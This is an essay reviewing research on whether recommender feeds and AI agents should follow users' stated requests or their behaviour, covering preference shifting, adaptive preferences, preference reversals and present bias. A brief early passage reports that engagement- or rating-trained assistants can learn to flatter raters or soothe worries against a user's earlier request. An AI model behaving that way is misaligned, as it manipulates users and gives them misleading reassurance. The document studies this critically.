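| Final reward | Her taste at the end | Ten clips |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Ten science videos |
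| Natural shifts reward | The taste she would have had each night with the baseline feed | Science, then clips |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste each night, which must follow its baseline course | The baseline feed |
| Myopic reward | Her taste tonight, ignoring later nights | Ten science videos |
| Privileged reward | The taste the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
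| ParetoUD | Every taste she could reach, none of which may lose out compared with the baseline | Five of each |

Real-time and final reward both encourage systems to influence people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time objective. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, such a system will change people's preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Final reward permits even more influence, because it ignores any objection the person has stopped making. In their example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them, and she ends up content. Carroll and colleagues see a similar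 effect in chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which can learn to flatter the rater.

Initial reward is the objective closest to deferring to an earlier request. It stops the app from weakening her taste for science. But if she had arrived with *s* at 0, it would have kept her on clips even if she later came to want science. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Optimizing for initial reward can also leave people miserable. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he lived it. A system that goes by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

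The natural shifts objective avoids holding her taste fixed, but it can serve preferences she doesn't have. By the seventh night the baseline feed would have lowered *s* to 5, so the app switches to clips. But she has watched only science, and her actual *s* is still 8.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD have the opposite fault of blocking change that she might welcome. ParetoUD permits only what every possible version of her would accept. Adding a clip to the baseline feed makes it worse for any version with *s* above 6, and removing one makes it worse for any version with *s* below 6, so the app can't improve on the baseline. ParetoUD would likewise stop a tutoring app from teaching her to love science.

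Ignoring the future works in this example but fails in others. Clickbait can please a user now and lose her trust later, and a myopic system can't account for that. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Choosing one privileged taste still leaves the designer to decide which taste is correct.

They conclude that designers must either make only the improvements that every version of a person would accept, and risk doing almost nothing, or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. The cautious option is harder for feeds because it requires a definition of doing nothing, and a feed always shows something.

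### Which self to defer to

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be a standard of justice if the available options have shaped those wants. He did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they have, or learning from experience that they dislike something.

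Elster's distinction suggests a test for the app. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, while a preference learned from experience tends to last. If the user stopped wanting science videos after they vanished from her feed, the app should make them easy to find again and see what she watches. If her old interest returns, the app has a reason to follow her earlier request. If she still picks clips when both are easy to find, scarcity no longer explains her choice. The test can't rule out every troubling cause, since she may keep picking clips out of habit rather than because of anything she has learned.

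L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices that change the chooser. Paul argues that before having a child, a person can't know what it will be like for them, and that having one may change what they care about most. They therefore can't choose by imagining the outcome and asking how much they would value it. They may be glad afterwards, but the choice will have helped shape the values they judge it by. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

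On this view, the earlier self doesn't know enough about what the new life would be like to reject it on that basis, and the later self's approval doesn't prove that the change was good. But the earlier self can still decide whether to find out, so an app would have to ask before it begins to broaden or redirect someone's tastes. Few evenings with an app are transformative in Paul's sense, though. A user can learn what a clip is like in seconds, and if her taste shifts over months, there is no single moment when she faces the decision.

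In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group with different values. He argues that she should evaluate each option by a weighted average of the values that her selves would have if she took it. In the example, give weight *w* to the initial taste and the rest to the final one. Ten nights of science score 80 by both tastes. Ten nights of clips score

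40*w* + 120(1 − *w*)

which is more than 80 only if *w* is below one half. Neither self automatically wins, so an early request counts for something without binding her forever. But the answer depends on the weight, and on comparing the strength of her tastes at different times. Pettigrew is writing about a person making her own decision. If a company chose the weights for her, it could justify either feed.

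### Changed tastes or better information

The later self has a stronger claim if she has simply learned more. *HorizonBench* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that tastes are stable, and that apparent changes in taste come from accumulated experience with a good. On that view, a user who asks for clips after a month of watching them may have learned that she enjoys them.

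How much a user can learn about her own tastes depends on what the app shows her. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their preferences by consuming things. In the model, they learn more from varied exposure than from items whose features are correlated. For instance, if every science video in her feed is also an hour long, she can't tell whether science or length bores her. If she then asked for less science, her request would be sincere but poorly informed, even though the app had not changed her taste.

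Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated some of these effects in a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. They randomly divided the 750 unseen films that the site rated most highly for each user into three equal sets. The site could recommend films from the first set. It asked users about films in the second set without recommending them, which made users think about those films. It did neither with the third. The main analysis followed 1,006 users for about six months in 2021.

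By the stricter of two measures, users watched about 3.2% of comparable films in the set the site recommended from, 1.4% in the set it had only asked about, and 1.2% in the third set. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains little of the effect. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%.

Before and after recommending a film, the site asked users how much they expected to like it and how sure they were. On average, recommendations did not change their certainty or the gap between their expectations and the site's prediction. But users who had been very unsure became somewhat more certain, and their expectations moved towards the prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the study, reports that information matters more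 than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

These results support deferring to what users want after a recommendation when it has given them accurate information. They don't show that tastes stay fixed, because the surveys measured what people expected of films they hadn't seen. MovieLens is also non-commercial and designed to give honest predictions of ratings. A feed that promotes whatever holds attention could just as easily lead uncertain users to false expectations.

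### Experiments that switch feeds on and off

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which replaced the personalised feeds of about two million randomly chosen users of an Indian video platform with random posts and compared these users with six million others. A random feed is close to the "natural" baseline of Carroll and colleagues. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mostly ones attacking India's Muslim minority. They shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. Users who had previously seen few toxic posts now saw more but didn't share more. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out changes of five percentage points or more.

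Kalra concludes that users act mostly on tastes they already have. In the experiment, a random feed reduced time on the platform by 35%, and the users it affected most reported spending more time on other apps. The experiment therefore does not show how these people would develop without a recommender, since many of them turned to another one.

Short exposure to a slanted feed also seems to change political views little. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they had built. They found that recommendations designed to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" had limited effects on political views. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is too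 short to test whether a taste wears away over months.

Experiments that switch off a feed's algorithm can miss a change in opinion that has already happened. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, making them 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change in either group.

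Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. This complicates deference to users. Following an account is a stated preference, and an app with a chronological feed seems to be deferring to it, but an earlier recommendation may have prompted the follow. To discount such follows, an app could record whether the user found an account herself or the feed suggested it first.

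The effect on opinion was modest, at 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. The estimate comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen to avoid the default feed, and they may differ from other users. Opinions about policy also differ from tastes in videos, since reading new facts or false claims may change a user's view of a war.

Even a lasting change in what people watch may not mean that their tastes have changed. Late-night viewing rose after the sleep-reminder campaign and stayed higher, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* found that the recommender had changed the mix of categories it showed. A company that looked only at the viewing figures could mistake the effect of its own recommendations for a change in what its users want.

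Experiments so far have found small changes in people's opinions and in whom they follow, but no large change in their tastes. This gives an app little reason to dismiss a user's later request as a product of its own recommendations. However, none of the experiments tracked people's tastes for years, and the participants had already used recommenders for a long time.

### Users who resist the drift

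People may also notice that a feed is changing them and resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when their opinions have moved too far from where they started. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, her current one and the recommended item. (In the full model, her friends' opinions replace her current one.) If she doesn't click, the average excludes the item and she moves back towards her original opinion.

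Suppose a user's original opinion is 0, the app always recommends items at 1, and the weights on her original opinion, her current opinion and the recommended item are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Now suppose she halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is more than 0.2 from its original value. A single click moves her opinion to at least 0.3, so she halves her chance of clicking again after every click. That chance falls towards zero, and her opinion returns to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a general version of this result for recommendations far enough from the user's original opinion.

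A user can protect her opinion by skipping almost everything the app recommends. If an item's value to her is 1 minus its distance from her opinion, skipping leaves her better off in the long run only if she cares more about keeping her opinion from drifting than about enjoying the content. The platform loses her clicks, but unless it knows why she stopped, it may conclude that she has lost interest in the subject. A setting that let her ask for less influence would give the platform better evidence of what she wants.

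The results come from theory and simulation. The model assumes that the user remembers her original opinion and can measure her distance from it, but she might not notice a slow shift. Friends who still click can also pass the app's influence on to her after she stops clicking. The model counts any change from her original opinion as a loss, so a user who was gradually learning to enjoy science would stop clicking on it too.

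## Experiments in which the answer depends on how one asks

Asking people for the same preference in two ways can produce contradictory answers within an hour, even when nothing has tempted them or changed their tastes. Psychologists found the best-known example with simple bets, and several economists then tried to eliminate the effect.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

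| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | $4 (35 chances in 36) | −$1 (1 in 36) | $3.86 |
| Long shot | $16 (11 in 36) | −$1.50 (25 in 36) | $3.85 |

People are offered two bets, a likely win and a long shot, that pay almost the same on average. Many choose the likely win. But if they own both bets and have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each, many of the same people ask more for the long shot. Since they prefer more money to less, their prices imply that they like the long shot better.

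Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted this pattern and tested for it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the hypothetical bets in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named a selling price for each bet separately. They chose the likely win about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the likely win only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that carelessness alone would have made the two kinds of reversal about equally common.

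The students had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Their preferences were just as strong, on average, for choices they later contradicted with their prices as for choices they didn't, so the strength of a preference didn't indicate whether it was stable.

Real money reduced the reversals but didn't remove them. In another of the experiments, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash. They made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. When their final choice was the likely win, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the test with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the likely win asked a higher price for the long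 shot.

Grether and Plott wrote that they designed their experiments to discredit this work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen explanations that would have made the reversals irrelevant to economists. For example, the students might not have tried because nothing was at stake, the word "sell" might have made them bargain, or they might have been indifferent and had to pick something. They might also have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid some students a flat fee and others according to how their bets turned out. They also allowed answers of "don't care" and asked some students for a value without mentioning a sale. When students chose the bet more likely to win, they reversed 56% of the time with the flat fee and 70% of the time with real stakes. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on the desk in front of participants,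 and still found reversals.

### Where the reversal comes from

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, so that no consistent ranking fits them. Or it could mean that a price and a choice measure different things. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the likely win but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5.50. The experimenter then offers her $4.75 in cash against each bet. Her answers show what went wrong:

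| What she takes | Source of the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| The long shot over the cash, and the cash over the likely win | Her preferences run in a circle | 10% |
| The cash over either bet | She priced the long shot too high | 66% |
| Either bet over the cash | She priced the likely win too low | 6% |
| The cash over the long shot, and the likely win over the cash | She did both | 18% |

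In the first row she prefers the likely win to the long shot, the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the likely win. In the other three rows, her choices are consistent with one another, and only her prices conflict with them. Most reversals therefore come from how people set prices, mainly for the long shot.

"Too high" here means only that the price is higher than her choices imply. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, warns that such labels don't establish that choices show the true preference and prices are biased. An analyst who took the prices as the standard could describe the same data as a bias in choosing.

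Tversky and colleagues explain the high prices by compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so people who set one give extra weight to the amount they could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people start from the prize and adjust down too little for the chance of losing. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing but had forgotten them when naming a price. If the compatibility account is right, prizes that aren't money should cause fewer reversals. Slovic reports that the rate fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two.

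The answer also depends on the question when the options carry no risk. Tversky and colleagues asked people about two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When people chose between them, 74% took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest sum they would accept today in exchange for each, 75% put a higher value on the later one. A company could therefore find its users patient or impatient depending on which question it asked.

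Asking people to choose also biases their answers. They tend to pick the option that is better on whatever matters most, because that is easy to justify. Slovic calls this the prominence effect. In one problem, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a much higher cost. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer.

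This complicates the common assumption about feeds that people describe their better intentions but choose according to their appetites. Here people's choices favoured clean air, while the values they stated favoured the computer. How noble an answer looks may depend on whether the question prompts people to justify it, which can happen both when they state a preference and when they make a choice.

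### Rating one video or picking from several

One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that his view of the long shot changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". The psychologist Christopher Hsee later showed that judging options separately rather than side by side can reverse a preference even when the question stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

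| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| People who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge.

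A viewer can tell at once whether a video looks polished, but may not notice how little it explains until she sees a better explanation. She might therefore rate a slick clip above a plain science video when she judges them separately, but pick the science video when she sees them side by side.

Users judge one item at a time when they give a star rating or answer a survey about whether a post was worth their time. They also judge each video alone in a feed that fills the screen with one video after another, but a page of thumbnails makes them compare videos. A user's behaviour on the two screens could imply opposite rankings of the same videos, in which case the company would have no single revealed preference to follow.

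The difference can also look like a conflict between words and behaviour. Suppose the user asks for more science on a settings page that lists science and celebrities together, then watches celebrity clips in a full-screen feed. This may be because the settings page let her compare the two and the feed didn't, but the company may conclude that she doesn't mean what she says or lacks self-control. The company could check by showing her science and celebrity thumbnails on the same page. If she taps the science videos there, her behaviour matches her request when both involve a comparison.

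Comparing the dictionaries gave people useful information about them, but that doesn't prove that comparing gives the better answer. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later argued that comparing can also make people care about differences they will never notice once they have only the thing they chose. A viewer who compares two videos may pick the one with the sharper picture, though either would have looked fine on its own. Because she will watch only one at a time, how she judges each video on its own deserves some weight.

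### Whether there was an answer before the question

Slovic opens his review with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks preferences are mostly like the third umpire's pitches. People have no list of preferences to consult for complex or unfamiliar options, so they work out a preference when someone asks, and the question affects how they do it.

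Simon and colleagues (2008) support this view with evidence about how long such preferences last. In their experiments, people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. If so, an answer that a platform stores for a year may reflect a preference that lasted only minutes.

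In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed instead that people have stable preferences but need practice and good reasons to discover them. Under this "discovered preference hypothesis", people's first answers to an unfamiliar question about bets are poor measurements of their real preferences, and the answers should improve with experience. Collins and James (2015) also give error a large role, explaining reversals by randomness in people's choices combined with the way researchers ask.

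Some experiments support Plott. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people value bets in repeated auctions with immediate feedback. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth the prices mostly agreed with the choices. Other researchers eliminated reversals by trading with inconsistent people until those people lost money. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed but cite several experiments in which people became more consistent with practice. Robert Sugden and his colleagues found in their own tests that inconsistencies often persisted despite repeated, paid experience.

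Experiments in which reversals disappear show that people's answers became consistent, but not that the answers reflect a preference people had all along. Someone who loses money whenever the prices she puts on options disagree with her choices between them has a reason to change one or the other, and changing either can make her consistent.

Users of a feed also have little chance to learn in the way Plott describes. They repeat the choice often, but a user who watches the clip never finds out how her evening would have gone with the documentary, and she faces no penalty for rating the documentary higher and then watching the clip. Even if Plott is right about auctions, years of scrolling may not make her answers more accurate.

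On a third view, people decide for themselves which of their answers counts. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, published emails from 2015 in which he and Kahneman argued about this. Kahneman accepted that choices depend on how someone asks, but thought that people often know which way of asking brings out what they really want. His example was a pair of questions about going to the theatre. If you lost your ticket on the way, would you buy another? If you lost the same amount in cash, would you still buy a ticket? Many people say no to the first and yes to the second, although the loss is the same. In an informal test, people who got the ticket question first often switched to buying when they heard the cash question. People who got the cash question first continued to say they would buy. Kahneman inferred that people trusted their answer to the cash question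 more.

Kahneman also described a case where this fails. People choose differently between the same two health programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost. When he and Tversky confronted people with their two answers, they were "dumbfounded" and couldn't say which was right. Kahneman concluded that there was no true preference in such cases. Sugden doubted that the successful cases were common, and suspected that people's opinions about which answer expresses their true self would also vary with the situation.

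Lichtenstein and Slovic had tried something similar with eleven of the students who played for money. They pointed out each student's inconsistency and urged him to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after seeing how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused. One of those two had priced the long shot at 550 points and the likely win at 400, though he always chose the likely win. In a transcript of his interview, Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the likely win, and bought that back for 401, leaving him 149 points poorer with no bet. He saw the problem at once, but he wouldn't cut his price below 400 "just to make myself look rational", and he still said he would be happier playing the likely win.

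The six who changed easily fit Kahneman's view, but they were answering an experimenter who wanted them to change. The student who held out seems to have had two sincere attitudes that no single ranking could express.

### Instructing an AI agent by words or by example

People can tell an AI agent what they want by describing their preferences or by letting it see their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods. They recruited American adults online and kept 267 of them for the analysis. Each person chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices while they wrote. Afterwards they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. The agents' choices could affect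 participants' pay, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

Ellis and Huang built two agents for each person from the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's first 13 choices and the other saw only the written instructions. This is how often each agent, and some variations on them, correctly predicted the later choices:

| What the agent saw | Correct predictions |
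|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between clearly unequal lotteries | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general prefer. The instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices did as well as the instructions if they were informative, either because the lotteries were closely matched or because they were designed to expose inconsistencies.

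The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey most of what the choices do. People left much of this information out of their own instructions, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. A company could draft a description from a user's behaviour and let her correct it, which would spare her the writing and leave her in control of the result.

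Which agent did better varied widely between people. The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of them, the one that saw instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before the second round, each person had to pick one of the agents to act for them. Among people whose agents didn't tie, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly different from guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users choose between "follow my words" and "follow my choices" may be a good way to respect them, but on this evidence it won't reliably give them the more accurate agent.

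Inconsistent people were harder to predict by either method, especially from their instructions. Some of the lottery pairs tested for a well-known pattern, in which a person prefers a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefers a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory of choice, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the preference. Each inconsistency of this kind was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent that saw instructions and 2.6 points for the one that saw choices. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who showed no such inconsistency.

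These results give only modest support to overriding what people say they want. The two agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, and since each question had two options, exactly one agent was right each time they disagreed. A three-point lead overall means that the choices were right in about 56% of the disagreements. An agent that always sided with past behaviour would have gone against a correct instruction in the other 44% or so.

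Past choices also had an advantage because Ellis and Huang measured success by later choices of the same kind. On MovieLens, members' own statements predicted their later ratings better than the site's behavioural signals did. Each kind of evidence seems to be best at predicting later evidence of the same kind. If Ellis and Huang had asked people to price the lotteries, the agent trained on choices might have predicted a preference for the likely win in cases where people priced the long shot higher. The lotteries also involved no temptation, and Ellis and Huang note that the comparison is harder to interpret when present bias makes people's choices differ from what they say.

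When choices and instructions conflict, which one an agent follows depends partly on its underlying model. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, which gave an agent both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two people who gave the same instructions could therefore have them followed at different rates without having asked for that.

### What a reversal justifies

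When a user's behavior contradicts what she said she wanted, the contradiction is as much a reason to distrust the behavior as the statement. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that researchers should be suspicious of preferences inferred from prices or from choices, because both change with the method. If the user asks for science on one screen and watches clips on another, the company has learned that her request, her viewing, or both depend on the screen. It needs some further reason to discard her request.

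Sometimes there is a reason to discount one of the answers. The student who forgot the odds when he named a price had missed a fact about the bet, so an analyst could discount his price by the same test that welfare economists use to exclude mistaken choices. A user who rated a video without noticing that it was an advertisement made a similar mistake. These reasons come from knowing how a person arrived at an answer, and they can justify discounting what people do as easily as what they say.

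Where no such reason exists, the company can do what Kahneman did and show the user both answers. It might tell her that she asked for science but mostly watches clips in the full-screen feed, and ask whether it should follow her request or her viewing. It should vary the order of the options and ask again on another day, since the framing of this question can also affect her answer. If her answer stays the same, the company has better evidence of what she wants than her request or her viewing alone provided. If it keeps changing, she may have no settled preference between the two, and the company can't defend an override by saying that it knows what she really wants.

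Her request may still deserve deference in that case. Mill's second ground for leaving people alone was that they live better by using their own judgement, which they can do when forming a preference as well as when reporting one. But whoever writes the question helps to form the answer. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys of environmental values should think of themselves as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people to build a view they can defend. For a feed, that would mean a settings page that shows her examples of the videos she would gain and lose if she made a request. A company that instead tries several wordings and keeps the one that produces the most requests for clips has also built its users' preferences, and can't cite them as independent evidence of what those users want.

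## Experiments on choosing ahead and choosing in the moment

People who choose one bet but put a higher price on another are answering two different questions. Many people also contradict themselves when the question stays the same and only its timing changes, and they do so mostly in one direction. They plan to have what is good for them, then take what is more enjoyable now. Present bias produces this pattern, as it did with the documentary and the clip. If a user's answers varied in no consistent direction, a company would have no reason to prefer one of them. But if she asks for clips at eleven at night, and the company can predict that she would have asked for a documentary that morning, it has a possible reason to set the later request aside.

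### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam without telling them it was an experiment. Each person chose an apple, a banana, crisps, nuts or one of two kinds of chocolate bar to receive a week later. When the researchers returned, they brought plenty of everything and asked what each person wanted now. They said they had no record of the orders, so nobody had to admit to a change of mind. They made some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry.

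| Hungry when ordering | Hungry a week later | Ordered fruit, out of 50 | Share of these who switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 23 | 82% |
| Yes | No | 28 | 69% |
| No | No | 37 | 62% |

In all, 99 people ordered fruit, and about 70 of them switched to an unhealthy snack. Of the 101 who ordered an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. The economist David Laibson's lecture slides, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), give a simpler version, in which 74% choose fruit for next week and 70% choose chocolate on the day, but those figures fit only the group that had just eaten both times. In the group that was hungry both times, 39 of the 50 people had ordered an unhealthy snack.

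Read and van Leeuwen reject the explanation that people switched because they had mispredicted their hunger, since those in the top and bottom rows were equally hungry both times and could have judged next week's appetite by their present one. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is but demand restraint from their future selves that they won't demand from themselves now.

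Hunger at the time of ordering did affect the orders, though. Among people who would be hungry on the day, 23 ordered fruit if they had just had lunch, and only 11 did if they were already hungry. How hungry someone is today doesn't affect what they will want next week. A user's request on Sunday may likewise depend partly on how she feels on Sunday, so a company can't assume the request is neutral just because she made it away from temptation.

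### Films that people meant to watch

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose real films, either one at a time or several at once for different days. Laibson's slides report that 66% of people picked a "lowbrow" film such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* for the same night, 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. The rest picked "highbrow" films such as *Schindler's List*. In a second experiment, with lottery tickets that paid out either instantly or in a later draw, people who chose in advance also took more of the worthy options.

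A taste for variety may explain some of the difference. Someone who picks a comedy for tonight and doesn't want two in a row will pick something weightier for next week, even without any present bias. Read and colleagues correctly predicted that people choosing several films at once would pick a more varied mix. They end the paper by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

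In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern among paying customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted and could hold three at a time for as long as they liked. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. A group of 145 people rated a sample of the films on how much each was something one *should* watch and how much one *wants* to watch it. A statistical model then extended the scores to the whole catalogue.

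Customers kept worthier films longer, but only slightly. The estimates imply that a customer would keep the highest-scoring film, the wartime documentary *Kokoda Frontline*, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The average rental lasted 12 days. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the two in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the worthier film came first and 11.3% of the time when it came second.

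The difference is in the predicted direction, but temptation didn't cause most of the reversals. If people swap films for ordinary reasons 11.3% of the time, temptation accounts for about 2 of the 13.3 percentage points, or roughly one reversal in seven. A company that treated every skipped documentary as a lapse of self-control would usually be wrong.

Customers may also have had a good reason to keep worthy films. Someone who is rarely in the mood for a documentary might want one at hand for when they are. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers closed some of the gap as they gained experience, without renting fewer worthy films. When they asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the other film had appealed more at the time, while 31.4% said they had been saving the worthy one for the right mood. Present bias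 explains the overall pattern better, but no one can tell from a viewing log which explanation fits a particular customer.

### Groceries exchanged at the door

Participants in the snack and film studies could not ask to be held to a plan. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, added that option in a trial with 389 customers of grocery shops in poor areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers joined a free delivery programme without knowing it was an experiment. Each ordered $10 worth of food a week ahead from a list of ten fruits and vegetables and ten sweet and salty snacks. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

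Before anyone could commit, 46% of customers exchanged something. Their final baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mainly from fat. For a later delivery, customers could choose between keeping the chance to exchange and committing to their order. Overall, 53% committed. Customers who had exchanged food earlier had the most use for a commitment, but only 44% of them made one, compared with 60% of those who hadn't exchanged anything. Offering the commitment had no detectable effect on the food people ended up with.

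Some Chicago customers may have declined the extra items out of politeness, to save the delivery person trouble. In Los Angeles, the script said that neither answer was any trouble, and the same pattern appeared.

Laibson (2018) distinguishes planners by how well they foresee their own behaviour. A sophisticated planner expects to give in later and may therefore want to lock in her choice. A naive planner, such as a smoker who is sure of quitting next week after years of failed attempts, sees no need to. A partly naive planner expects to give in, but less than she actually will. Naivety would explain why people who had exchanged food turned down commitment, but they may also have done so because they liked exchanging food.

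Sadoff and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by estimating how much people valued various characteristics of food. They made one estimate from the advance orders and another from choices at the door. The typical person who exchanged food lost about 5% of the basket's value to them according to the first estimate, and gained about as much according to the second. A third estimate used only foods that people had treated the same way both times. It goes further than Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which would leave the exchanged foods unranked, because it requires assuming that people value those foods for the same reasons as the rest. According to this estimate, half of the people who exchanged food were worse off for doing so.

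They then predicted what three policies would do, as a share of all customers:

| Policy | Customers affected | Worse off by the advance standard | Worse off by the standard of the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment to everyone | About 20% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| Hold everyone to their advance order | About 45% | About 15% | About 30% |
| Hold only people whom exchanging harms by the third standard | About 20% | 0.2% | 7% |

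(A customer can be worse off by the advance standard when held to her own order because the estimates draw on all the food choices, and she may have exchanged an item for one that scores higher.)

The targeted policy is the best argument in these studies for overriding people's choices for their own welfare. It harms few people by either standard, and a platform has far more data per person than a grocer with one order. Other research suggests that targeting is feasible. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn found that a two-question measure of how much people favour the present, with real payoffs, predicted what they bought at the grocery shop. But the targeted policy remains a prediction, and Sadoff and colleagues used estimates from the same food choices to pick its targets and to judge its results. Someone would still have to try it and ask the customers held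 to their orders what they thought of it.

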